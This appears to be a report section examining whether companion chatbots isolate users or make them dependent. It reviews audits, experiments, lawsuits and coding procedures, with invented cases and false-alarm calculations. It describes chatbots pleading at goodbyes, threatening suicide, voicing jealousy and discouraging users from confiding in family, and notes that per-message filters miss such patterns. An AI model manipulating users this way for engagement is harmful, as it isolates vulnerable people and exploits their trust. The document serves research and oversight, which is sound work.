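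It may be hard to tell whether a script or the training produced a particular message. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology's study of manipulative design, notes that such patterns can emerge from a model's output without any designer intending them. It adds that different platforms show different patterns, which suggests that design choices often contribute to them. An investigator could look for those choices in the character's written instructions, the reward signals and product test results. The instructions would be the easiest to interpret because they are in plain language.

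### Churn, reputation and safety rules

Pressure on users to stay can also drive them away. In the invented example, suppose a share q of Policy B's users quit because they find it too clingy, while nobody quits under Policy A. B's average over everyone who started is then 144(1 − q) minutes, which is below A's 100 if q is more than about 31 percent. In that case, a provider that counted everyone who started would prefer A.

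Whether the provider notices users leaving depends on what it measures and for how long. People who tire of a chatbot after two months will not show up in a seven-day test. Meta's depth measure includes only people who used the product during the test, so its average would omit anyone who had already quit, though Meta's breadth measure would register their absence. The most dependent users are probably the least likely to quit, so the risk of losing customers does little to protect them.

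Meta's reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's about 71 percent of the time on user conversations, far more than usual, but engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent and the replies became crowded with emojis. The team concluded that it had optimized too hard for an imperfect score, and it now keeps the rate at which the reward model favors a new version below 65 percent. This safeguard protects engagement from bad optimization, but it would not stop a model from increasing engagement by making a user dependent.

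Users can also push a company to make its chatbot encourage more attachment. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year.

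Bad publicity is a more consistent restraint, at least on behavior that outsiders can find. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). But an outside tester could easily miss a model that behaves badly only with a small group of vulnerable users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

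Providers have also added their own rules. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teen version, released in August 2026, may not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan objects that OpenAI knows how to make the product safer but has not done so for adults. The rule would stop a chatbot from telling a teenager that it will miss her, but it would still allow the question about what Ruth's sister said last week, because that question expresses no feelings.

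### What providers say about time spent

OpenAI and Meta describe their targets differently. Nie and colleagues write that Meta's social chatbots are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, its principles included "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026).

Reece doubted that a company that earns money from advertisements could avoid optimizing for more of them. An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) also predicted that this promise would be harder to keep than the company's promises about privacy. Both predictions were made before the advertising business had much of a record.

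A more immediate problem is that the promise covers only one metric. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people have done what they came for, but that it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over the advertisements, cited reporting that the company already optimized for daily active users (*OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*). A provider could keep a promise about time spent and still choose Policy B, which brings people back on six days instead of five.

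OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 percent chatted for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The low average fits the company's promise and suggests that most teenagers do not spend their evenings as Ruth did. But it reveals little about the heaviest users. Among a million teenagers, 2 percent would be 20,000 people, and a regulator looking for dependence would want to start with their conversations.

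## What the evidence shows about isolation, dependence and leaving

The working definition depends on what a reasonable observer would expect a chatbot's behavior to do to a user. An observer can judge this better with evidence of what similar behavior has done to other people. Some studies show that chatbots use a tactic, such as pleading with someone who says goodbye. Others show that a tactic changes what people do in the next few minutes. Very few studies follow people for as long as three months, the period over which Ruth lost her confidants.

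### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and his co-authors (2026) collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six real companion apps. GPT-4o chatted with each app for four exchanges in place of human users, and the researchers then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now".

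On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37 percent) used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI, Replika and Talkie in between. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental wellbeing and used none of them. Including it would lower the overall rate to 31 percent. Another version of the paper gives 43 percent, but 37 percent matches the counts for each app, and De Freitas summarized the result in April 2026 as "over one-third".

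This audit shows that the tactics are common and that apps use them on new users. It cannot show whether the tactics become more or less common over months of use.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults in the United States. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied either politely or with one of the tactics, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

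| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed after goodbye | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral reply) | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at something still to come | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acting out physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
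| Saying it is too soon to leave | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics tested in the experiment kept people longer than a polite goodbye did. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that all six tactics worked, but the experiment did not test the sixth, ignoring the goodbye.

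The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The researchers say that manipulative goodbyes increased engagement up to 14 times. That figure must refer to the number of messages, since people stayed about six times as long, or roughly 80 extra seconds. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the same reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so its effect does not depend on an established bond.

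Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages but none of the extra time, perhaps because people sent a quick complaint and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied again. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent of participants were polite about it, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

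These are good experiments, and they show that a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can change what people do next. They are weaker evidence that the hint is manipulative. Jessie said there was one more thing, as a friend at the door might, and it was reasonable to ask what it was. The hint also didn't make people more inclined to quit the app, whereas pretending to restrain the user and claiming to need them did. The risk of losing customers may therefore discourage those clumsier tactics but not the hint, which was the most effective.

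Keeping a user for an extra 80 seconds falls far short of entrapment. If a companion tried to delay users every evening, the delays could add up, or users could learn to ignore the attempts. These experiments don't show which would happen.

### Leaving a relationship

People can find it hard to leave an AI companion even when they want to. Chen and Hiniker interviewed people whose AI relationships had lasted from a month to two years. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but her companion's farewell was so emotional that she wondered whether to keep the app. A young man wanted to leave the Kindroid app but kept going back, partly because his companions could wave and move their mouths as they talked.

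In the most alarming case, a woman was dating a Character.AI companion that another user had created from a character in a novel. It seemed gentlemanly at first, but later it insulted her and told her to change out of a dress she planned to wear to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened suicide. She ended the relationship, but said she was now scared to try another one.

Each of these behaviors has a counterpart in coercive control cases, and this time they happened to one person in one relationship. Engagement targets may not be the cause, though. The character in the novel had a mental illness, so the chatbot may just have been playing that character.

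Six of the 16 relationships had ended when the researchers spoke to the participants, so users can leave. But a study this small cannot show how often companions make leaving difficult.

### Control and manipulation in early Replika chats

An older study, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to measuring control, although its percentages are easy to misread. It analyzed 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations that users posted on the app's main Reddit forum between 2017 and 2023.

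The researchers identified 10,314 instances of harmful behavior by the chatbot and sorted them into 13 types. They classed 639 of these instances (6.2 percent) as control and 365 (3.5 percent) as manipulation, or about 1.8 percent and about 1 percent of all the excerpts.

Even those lower figures don't describe ordinary use, because people post screenshots of funny, touching or disturbing exchanges and rarely post the dull ones. GPT-4o classified most of the excerpts, and its agreement with human coders was only acceptable.

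The study's examples are more useful than its rates. When one user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". That fits the study's definition of control, which covers coercive behavior and open claims to dominance. The study defines manipulation more broadly than the working definition does, and includes persuading users to buy things. In one case, Replika asked for a necklace that the user couldn't afford, and the user promised to try to get it. This may be unfair commercial pressure, but it would not by itself make anyone dependent or isolated.

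Zhang and colleagues show that the companion app Replika produced controlling messages years before the current generation of models. They usually had only a few exchanges from each conversation, so they could not show whether any user experienced a pattern of such messages. Replika has also changed a lot since 2023, so the study is best read as a record of how the app used to behave.

### Dependence

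To measure how common dependence is in ordinary use, researchers need conversations that users did not select. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has such conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually.

The researchers mainly looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They also rated each conversation for four conditions that might increase this risk, including attachment and dependence. In a case of severe dependence, the user says something like "I can't get through my day without you".

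Severe dependence appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 10,000 of them daily. AI-written summaries describe people who asked whether to shower or eat first and who worried about reaching their message limit. Most users with moderate or severe dependence still had some support from other people, but a substantial proportion appeared to have none left.

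Some of these users avoided other sources of help even though Claude had recommended them. The ratings therefore show that dependent people use Claude, but not that Claude made them dependent. The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a user had been independent three months earlier. Ruth's evenings would probably have received low ratings for the same reason.

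The study adds real-world support to the concern about training on user approval. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

Experiments that last several weeks can provide better evidence about causes. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, report one in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and gave them different kinds of topics to discuss. Participants who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less.

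The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so they could not tell whether it caused these problems or whether lonely people simply chatted more. Differences between the assigned groups were small and mixed. For instance, people assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment could not test whether people would have been better off without one.

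*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about design. In trials with more than 3,500 people, the researchers varied how relationship-seeking an AI model was. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but showed growing signs of attachment to them. A month of use had no measurable benefit for their psychological or social health.

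Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a chatbot's behavior can produce dependence. The researchers varied the behavior themselves, and attachment grew while enjoyment fell, which makes it harder to argue that people were just using a product they liked. But attachment after a month is much milder than the dependence Sharma's team rated as severe, and many people are attached to things that do them no harm.

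Some designs may produce dependence by making the user feel needed. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she meant it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that a companion never imply that it has needs the user must meet. It also recommends against showing jealousy or distress when someone leaves. Flourish's record in the audit suggests that a company can follow the second recommendation.

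### Isolation

A chatbot could isolate someone by criticizing the people around her, by presenting itself as the only one who understands her, or just by taking up her evenings. An observer could find the first two tactics in a record of the conversations, but the third might not show in any message.

Chen and Hiniker found examples of both tactics. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her AI companion said they might not understand how much the concert meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people did not understand. Another woman's companion expressed jealousy of her boyfriend. To placate it, she began calling him her "boy best friend", and it responded slightly better. She still visited his city, and while she was there the app sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with him.

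Sharma's team found something similar in one group of Claude conversations about relationships. Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Users had asked for these verdicts, often repeatedly, and seldom questioned them. Claude heard only one side of each story, so its confidence was unjustified. But some of those partners may have been abusive, and a woman who leaves an abusive partner on good advice is not being isolated. It is often impossible to tell from a single conversation whether the user was being isolated or well advised.

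Google DeepMind has tested whether speaking badly of other people works. In its study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read information cards, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. One version of the model was also told to use manipulative techniques, while another had only that goal and a rule against deceiving people.

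In the policy conversations, the first version used a manipulative technique in 30.3 percent of its replies and the second in 8.8 percent, yet the two were often about equally good at changing people's minds. Conversations in which the model maligned other people or groups were associated with more belief change, while appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less. The finding on guilt and fear fits De Freitas's experiments, in which needy goodbyes irritated people.

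These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The experiments also excluded companionship, and turning someone against a policy's opponents is very different from turning her against her sister. The experiments do show that the number of manipulative messages is a poor guide to their effect, so an observer could not infer how isolated Ruth would become from the fact that she received forty.

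Direct tests of isolation have produced mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion for ten minutes a day or to play word games. After 21 days, the companion had made no significant difference overall to people's relationships or social health. However, participants who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely without AI assistants, but this finding mainly concerned productivity use.

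Chatbots can also relieve loneliness. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and the benefit recurred over a week of daily use. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt lonely while traveling and sent her companion a photo of the place. The reply recommended a restaurant and included a story about eating there on a business trip. She no longer felt lonely, even though she knew the trip was made up.

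A person can feel less lonely while becoming more isolated. Ruth might have reported less loneliness at the end of every evening even as she gradually stopped calling her sister. To find out whether this happens often, a study would have to run for more than three weeks and measure both how people feel and whom they talk to.

### Allegations in the lawsuits

The most detailed descriptions of isolation come from lawsuits by bereaved families. Their lawyers chose which messages to quote, and the companies dispute that chatbots caused the deaths.

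In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. The complaint alleges that when he mentioned being close to his brother, ChatGPT replied that the brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother about his pain.

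If the quotations are accurate, these messages are clearly isolating, and they came from a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, since months of messages can include many referrals to a hotline as well as advice to keep something from a parent. Anyone judging the whole record would have to decide how much the referrals offset the rest.

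The suits against Character.AI describe romantic attachment and hostility to parents. Zhang and colleagues mention the first suit, which Megan Garcia of Florida filed in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. He had formed a romantic relationship with one of the app's characters, and Garcia alleges that the character told him to stay faithful to it. In a Texas case, parents allege that after their 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents and said it had no hope for his parents.

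Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle these cases and several others, so no jury in those cases will decide whether the chatbots isolated anyone.

More suits against OpenAI have followed. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated cases. Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

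The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how common isolation is. Publicity and an active group of lawyers can increase the number of suits, and most people who drift away from their friends will never sue. The cases are more useful for the records they may reveal. Raine's parents had months of his conversations, which are much closer to what the working definition requires than anything the large studies could examine.

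### Which effects are well established

| Effect | Chatbots use the tactic | The tactic affects users | The effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructed leaving | Yes, on five of six apps | Yes, for a minute or so after a goodbye | A few interviews |
| Dependence | Yes, in interviews | Attachment grew in month-long trials | Unknown beyond a month |
| Isolation | Yes, in interviews and some Claude conversations | No overall effect in a 21-day trial | Allegations in a few lawsuits |

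Of the three effects, only the effect on leaving a conversation is well established, and it is the smallest. An observer who sees a companion chatbot plead or tease whenever users say goodbye can reasonably expect it to delay them. There is decent experimental evidence that a chatbot designed to seek a relationship increases users' attachment, but it is still uncertain whether that attachment grows into serious dependence.

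The evidence for isolation comes from a small number of people, most of whom came to researchers' or lawyers' attention because something unusual had happened to them. The 21-day trial doesn't rule out isolation, because 183 participants are probably too few to detect an effect that is serious for one user in a hundred, and ten minutes a day is much less than Ruth's evenings.

An observer therefore needs evidence from the particular record before expecting a companion chatbot to isolate its user. In Ruth's case, that evidence would be the direction of the forty messages and the fact that she stopped mentioning her sister and friends.

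## Applying the definition to conversation records

An observer must reach a conclusion from the several thousand messages in Ruth's conversations, and a second observer who follows the same steps should usually reach the same one. Researchers who study abusive relationships have worked on this problem for decades, and others have recently begun to label large numbers of chatbot conversations. None of their instruments fits the working definition without changes, but an investigator could combine parts of them into a procedure.

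### Scales for abusive relationships

*Development and Validation of a Coercive Control Measure for Intimate Partner Violence* (Dutton, Goodman and Schmidt, 2005) treats coercion as a demand linked to a credible threat. Its survey has three lists. Forty-eight items cover demands about matters such as leaving the house, spending time with friends or ending the relationship. Thirty-one cover threatened consequences, from humiliation to the partner's own suicide. Thirteen cover surveillance, or ways to check whether the person obeyed, such as keeping track of phone calls.

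The researchers tested the survey on 757 adults in and around Boston and Washington. People who reported more coercion also reported more demands, surveillance and fear. The link with fear held after the researchers accounted for physical, sexual and psychological abuse, so the scale seems to measure something that a count of assaults would miss.

The list of threats is the least useful part for chatbots. It would cover the Character.AI companion that threatened suicide during a breakup, but Ruth's chatbot never threatened anything. The surveillance list also helps little, because the working definition excludes monitoring. The list of demands is more useful if an investigator treats it as a list of subjects. For example, a coder can ask whether the chatbot tended to encourage or discourage Ruth from seeing her friends whenever they came up, rather than whether it forbade her to see them.

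The coder also has to decide whether to count how often each tactic is used or how many different tactics appear. Jennifer Hardesty, who studies partner violence at the University of Illinois, argues in an interview with the university that frequency is more revealing, because a controlling partner may use only a few tactics but use them constantly. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that resists every goodbye in the same way should worry an investigator more than one that tries six tactics once each.

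### Codebooks for chatbots

The codebook in *Agentic Relationship Harm* covers people who ask an AI agent to help them manipulate someone else. Of its 13 labels, six name tactics, including isolation and relationship exclusivity, four concern the agent's use of tools, memory and scheduling, and three record whether the reply was harmful, protective or a refusal.

The researchers gave a small model 110 prompts, half from would-be manipulators and half from their potential victims. The model gave harmful help in 69 percent of the manipulators' cases. A general safety instruction reduced this only to 60 percent, while a filter built on the codebook reduced it to zero. The zero is less informative because the filter blocked whatever the AI judge had marked as harmful and the same judge then graded the results, but a second AI judge also found no harmful help.

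One of the filter's mistakes is relevant to companion chatbots. A user asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that nobody else understood her. The model correctly explained the tactic, but the filter flagged the explanation because it contained language of exclusivity. Someone coding conversation records who looked only for such language would make the same mistake if a chatbot warned its user about a controlling boyfriend.

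Two other codebooks deal with chatbots and their own users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, defines eight risky behaviors. One, "attachment reinforcement," means asking the user to stay or return because the chatbot itself needs it. An ordinary offer to talk again later doesn't count. Another, "human-replacement encouragement," means presenting AI as better than people or as a substitute for them. The study's best detector was correct in about 86 percent of the cases it flagged, and it found 76 percent of the cases that a human had marked.

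*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) codes the user's side of 114 conversation histories that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI. Signs of emotional overreliance appeared in 63 percent of the histories but only 10 percent of the users' messages. Observable harm appeared in about 11 percent of the histories. If nearly two-thirds of ordinary users show at least one sign, a single sign is very weak evidence.

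AI models could detect 12 of the 14 kinds of overreliance reasonably well. They missed every instance of the other two, though the histories contained only six in total. In these instances, users said they no longer needed to talk to others or returned compulsively, which are among the signs that someone investigating isolation and dependence would most want to find.

Human coders agreed more in Nguyen and colleagues' study than in *Agentic Relationship Harm*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the median was 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the harm label in *Agentic Relationship Harm*. This is probably because it is easier to agree on whether a user asked for comfort than on whether a reply advanced a manipulative strategy. Coders should therefore record specific acts and apply the label "manipulation" only at the final step.

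### The procedure

1. Choose the period. Twelve weeks is long enough for habits to change, and *Psychometric Properties of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale* uses a checklist that covers the past three months. The investigator should fix the dates before reading anything, so that nobody can select the worst month, and then divide the period into three blocks of four weeks.

2. Code each session. Two coders work separately, with the sessions shuffled so that they do not know which came late. They note each time the user says goodbye or mentions someone else, and what the chatbot does next. They also note when it encourages outside contact and when the user expresses reliance on it. Counting opportunities as well as acts keeps heavy use from looking like manipulation.

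3. Compare with a baseline. *Investigating Violence and Control Dyadically in a Help-Seeking Sample from Mozambique* sets its cutoff for controlling behavior at two standard deviations above the average in a normal sample. The study's own participants had sought help, so their average would have made a lot of control look ordinary. Companion apps present the same difficulty, because manipulative goodbyes were common in De Freitas's audit. The baseline should therefore come from chatbots whose makers do not train or select them for engagement.

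4. Weigh the trend. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sorted 810 simulated conversations into four types: low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery after a rise. Two records with the same total can belong to different types, and a rise that continues to the last week is worse than one that the provider corrected.

5. Look for justification. The coders compare the chatbot's conduct with what the user said they wanted, and check what happened when the user asked it to stop.

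6. Decide. The investigator applies the three conditions of the working definition, including whether the conduct serves engagement, and gives reasons. "Not enough evidence" should be an available answer.

### Three invented records

Owen talks to a companion chatbot. Marta is learning Portuguese with an AI tutor that counts her daily streak and sends reminders. Idris lives alone, knows few people and relies on an emotional support bot.

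Suppose chatbots in the baseline set resist 4 percent of goodbyes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The cutoff is then 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 percent. Suppose they also belittle someone in an average of 3 percent of the sessions in which the user mentions other people, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. That cutoff is 8 percent. Each cell in the table shows the values for weeks 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12.

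| | Owen's companion | Marta's tutor | Idris's support bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 24, 34, 46 | 20, 22, 21 | 40, 52, 60 |
| Goodbyes resisted | 2 of 20, 9 of 30, 20 of 40 | 6 of 20, 6 of 20, 6 of 20 | 1 of 36, 1 of 48, 0 of 56 |
| Sessions mentioning others in which the chatbot belittles them | 1 of 20, 3 of 15, 5 of 10 | 0 of 4, 0 of 5, 0 of 4 | 0 of 8, 0 of 9, 0 of 12 |
| Sessions urging outside contact | 4, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 15, 18 |
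| Sessions in which the user expresses reliance | 1, 4, 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 12, 18, 20 |
| People the user reports seeing or calling | 5, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 2 |

Owen's record meets the definition. His companion resisted 31 of 90 goodbyes (34 percent) and belittled his friends in 9 of 45 sessions (20 percent). Both rates are far above the cutoffs, and both reached 50 percent in the last block. He stayed an average of nine minutes longer after a resisted goodbye, so the conduct served engagement. In week 2 he had said that he wanted to see more of his friends, and the record contains no justification for working against that.

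The last block contains only ten sessions in which Owen mentioned other people, so the investigator should check how much the result depends on each one. If two of the five criticisms were fair, because the friend had borrowed money and never repaid it, the rate for the block would fall to 30 percent, still well above the cutoff.

Marta's tutor resisted 30 percent of her goodbyes, usually by offering one more exercise to save her streak. The record does not meet the definition, although an investigator who used only the cutoff would treat it much like that of Owen's companion. Marta had asked for daily practice because she had an exam coming up, and that goal justifies the pressure. The rate of resistance also never rose, the tutor never criticized her friends, and the evening reminders stopped when she turned them off in week 6. The conclusion might change if the app had ignored her settings,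 or if the extra exercises were too easy to teach her anything.

Idris would score worst on a scale that added up use and reliance. He expressed reliance in 50 sessions, compared with 14 for Owen. But his support bot resisted only 2 of 140 goodbyes and encouraged outside contact in 43 sessions. Idris depends on the bot, but a reasonable observer wouldn't expect the bot's conduct to make him dependent or cut him off from anyone. The record does not meet the definition, though he may still need help.

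A provider that knew the codebook could add "Why not call a friend?" to every tenth reply, so coders should check whether the encouragement is specific and whether the bot returns to it later. Idris mentioned a chess club in week 5. If the bot asked about it in week 6, that would be better evidence of concern for his interests than a dozen stock suggestions.

Ruth's record is harder to judge than Owen's because her chatbot never belittled anyone. The coders would have to record whether each of the forty messages about other people leaned toward or away from contact. Suppose 36 leaned away. If each message were equally likely to lean either way, 36 or more would lean away in about one in ten million records. But Ruth often said she was tired, and a sensible friend would also have told her to rest. The coders could make a fairer comparison by giving her messages to a baseline chatbot and coding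 its replies. If 20 of those leaned away, the evidence would be the difference between 20 and 36.

### Why a message filter passes the companion

Suppose each of Owen's 104 sessions contains 40 messages from the companion, or 4,160 in all. If each resisted goodbye and each session with a belittling remark accounts for one message, the pattern consists of 40 messages, just under 1 percent of the total. Someone who read 50 of the companion's messages at random would have about a 62 percent chance of seeing none of those 40.

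A filter scores each message separately. One of the 40 is "Have fun. I hope she asks about you this time." Another is "Before you go, I thought of something about your dad." Suppose the filter rates messages for harm from 0 to 10 and blocks any that score 7 or higher. None of the 40 scores above 4, so they all pass. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch some of them, but it would also block many everyday remarks between friends.

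The two relevant codes from Akpinar and colleagues would not catch these examples either, because the companion does not say that it needs Owen to stay or claim to be better than his friend. Their detectors identify plainer statements and work best when someone adds up the results over time. In conversations from people whose chatbots had encouraged delusions, attachment reinforcement was about seven times more likely than usual in a reply if the previous reply contained it. Akpinar and colleagues say that one detection is not evidence of harm, and that nobody has yet established which patterns predict harm.

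### False alarms

A provider could not have people code every record by hand, so it would have to automate most of the procedure. Suppose it has 1,000,000 users and its chatbot manipulates 0.5 percent of them. Suppose also that the automated test flags 80 percent of the manipulated users (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of the other users (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
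|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Unaffected | 49,750 | 945,250 | 995,000 |
| Total | 53,750 | 946,250 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 53,750 flags are right, or about 7 percent. Most are wrong because unaffected users far outnumber affected ones, so even a 5 percent error rate among the unaffected produces most of the flags. For half of the flags to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.6 percent.

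Tests of coercive control between partners look much better because researchers use them on groups in which it is common. *Evaluating the Chinese Revised Controlling Behaviors Scale (C-CBS-R)* (Tiwari, Fong and colleagues, 2015) describes interviews with 200 women in Hong Kong whose partners had been violent. The researchers judged that 91 of the women were living under coercive control. They chose the questionnaire score that best separated these women from the others, then tested that cutoff on the half of the sample they had held back. It had a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and 87 percent of its positive results were correct. (The reported overall accuracy of 93 percent is impossible if the first two figures are exact.) If only 0.5 percent of the people tested were affected, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct in about 9 percent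 of its positive results.

Human review helps, but at two hours per record, reviewing all 53,750 flagged records would occupy about 60 people for a year. If the reviewers recognized 90 percent of the true cases and cleared 95 percent of the false ones, they would confirm 3,600 true cases and about 2,490 false ones, so about four in ten confirmed cases would still be wrong.

Current labeling tools also need this second stage. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to apply 28 codes to 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Two researchers checked the 133 messages that the model had labeled as users expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. Moore, Anthis and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people read the messages.

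Flags are therefore a poor basis for automatic sanctions. Fining the provider for each flag would mostly punish it for harmless conversations and give it a strong reason to make its chatbot cold or stop keeping records. Suspending flagged accounts would take a companion away from nearly 50,000 people it had not manipulated. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate closed.

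Audits can make better use of an imperfect test because they do not need to know which users are affected. An auditor who knows the error rates can subtract the expected false alarms from the share of users flagged:

affected share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In this example, (5.375% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 0.5%, which is the correct answer. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 5.3% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would mean that only 0.1% of users were affected.

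Comparing two versions of a chatbot is safer, because the false alarms largely cancel out. Suppose the test flags 5.4 percent of users under one version and 6.9 percent under another. Dividing the 1.5-point difference by 0.75 gives an estimate that the second version manipulates an additional 2 percent of users, or 20,000 people in a million. This estimate holds only if the test makes errors at the same rate for both versions. The auditor could then read a small sample of flagged records from each version to see what had changed.

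### Who could hold the records

Reading a user's whole conversation history intrudes on much more than their relationship with the chatbot. Owen's record contains his health worries and his father's, and his friends never agreed to let anyone read what he said about them. Akpinar and colleagues reduce the intrusion by analyzing only the chatbot's replies. The replies would be enough to find pleading, but an investigator who could not read Owen's messages would not know that he had wanted to see his friends more, or that he gradually stopped mentioning them.

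The provider already has the records, so having it check them would avoid making more copies. But it would be checking its own product and could choose a baseline that made the product look good. A regulator would be more independent, but people would have good reason to object if a government agency held millions of intimate conversations. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized cases with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. Removing names offers limited protection, since the personal details in a twelve-week history may still identify someone.

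A reasonable compromise would leave the records with the provider and let an independent auditor run its own software on the provider's systems. Nguyen and colleagues show that this is technically feasible, because they used open models on their own machines and sent no conversations to outside AI companies. The software would export only counts. The auditor would read full records only with the user's consent or under a court order, and would delete any copies when the audit ended.

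Relying on consent leaves out many conversations. Of the 303 people in the survey that supplied Nguyen's data, 167 agreed to donate their conversations, and 37 of those provided only screenshots. The people most attached to a companion may be the least willing to let someone investigate it.

### What a chat cannot show about life offline

By the last block, Owen mentions seeing or calling only one person. He may have lost touch with the other four, or he may see them so often that he no longer thinks to mention it. He could also be telling a different chatbot about them. Moore and colleagues warn that chat logs often leave out part of a person's history with chatbots, and no log covers the rest of the person's life.

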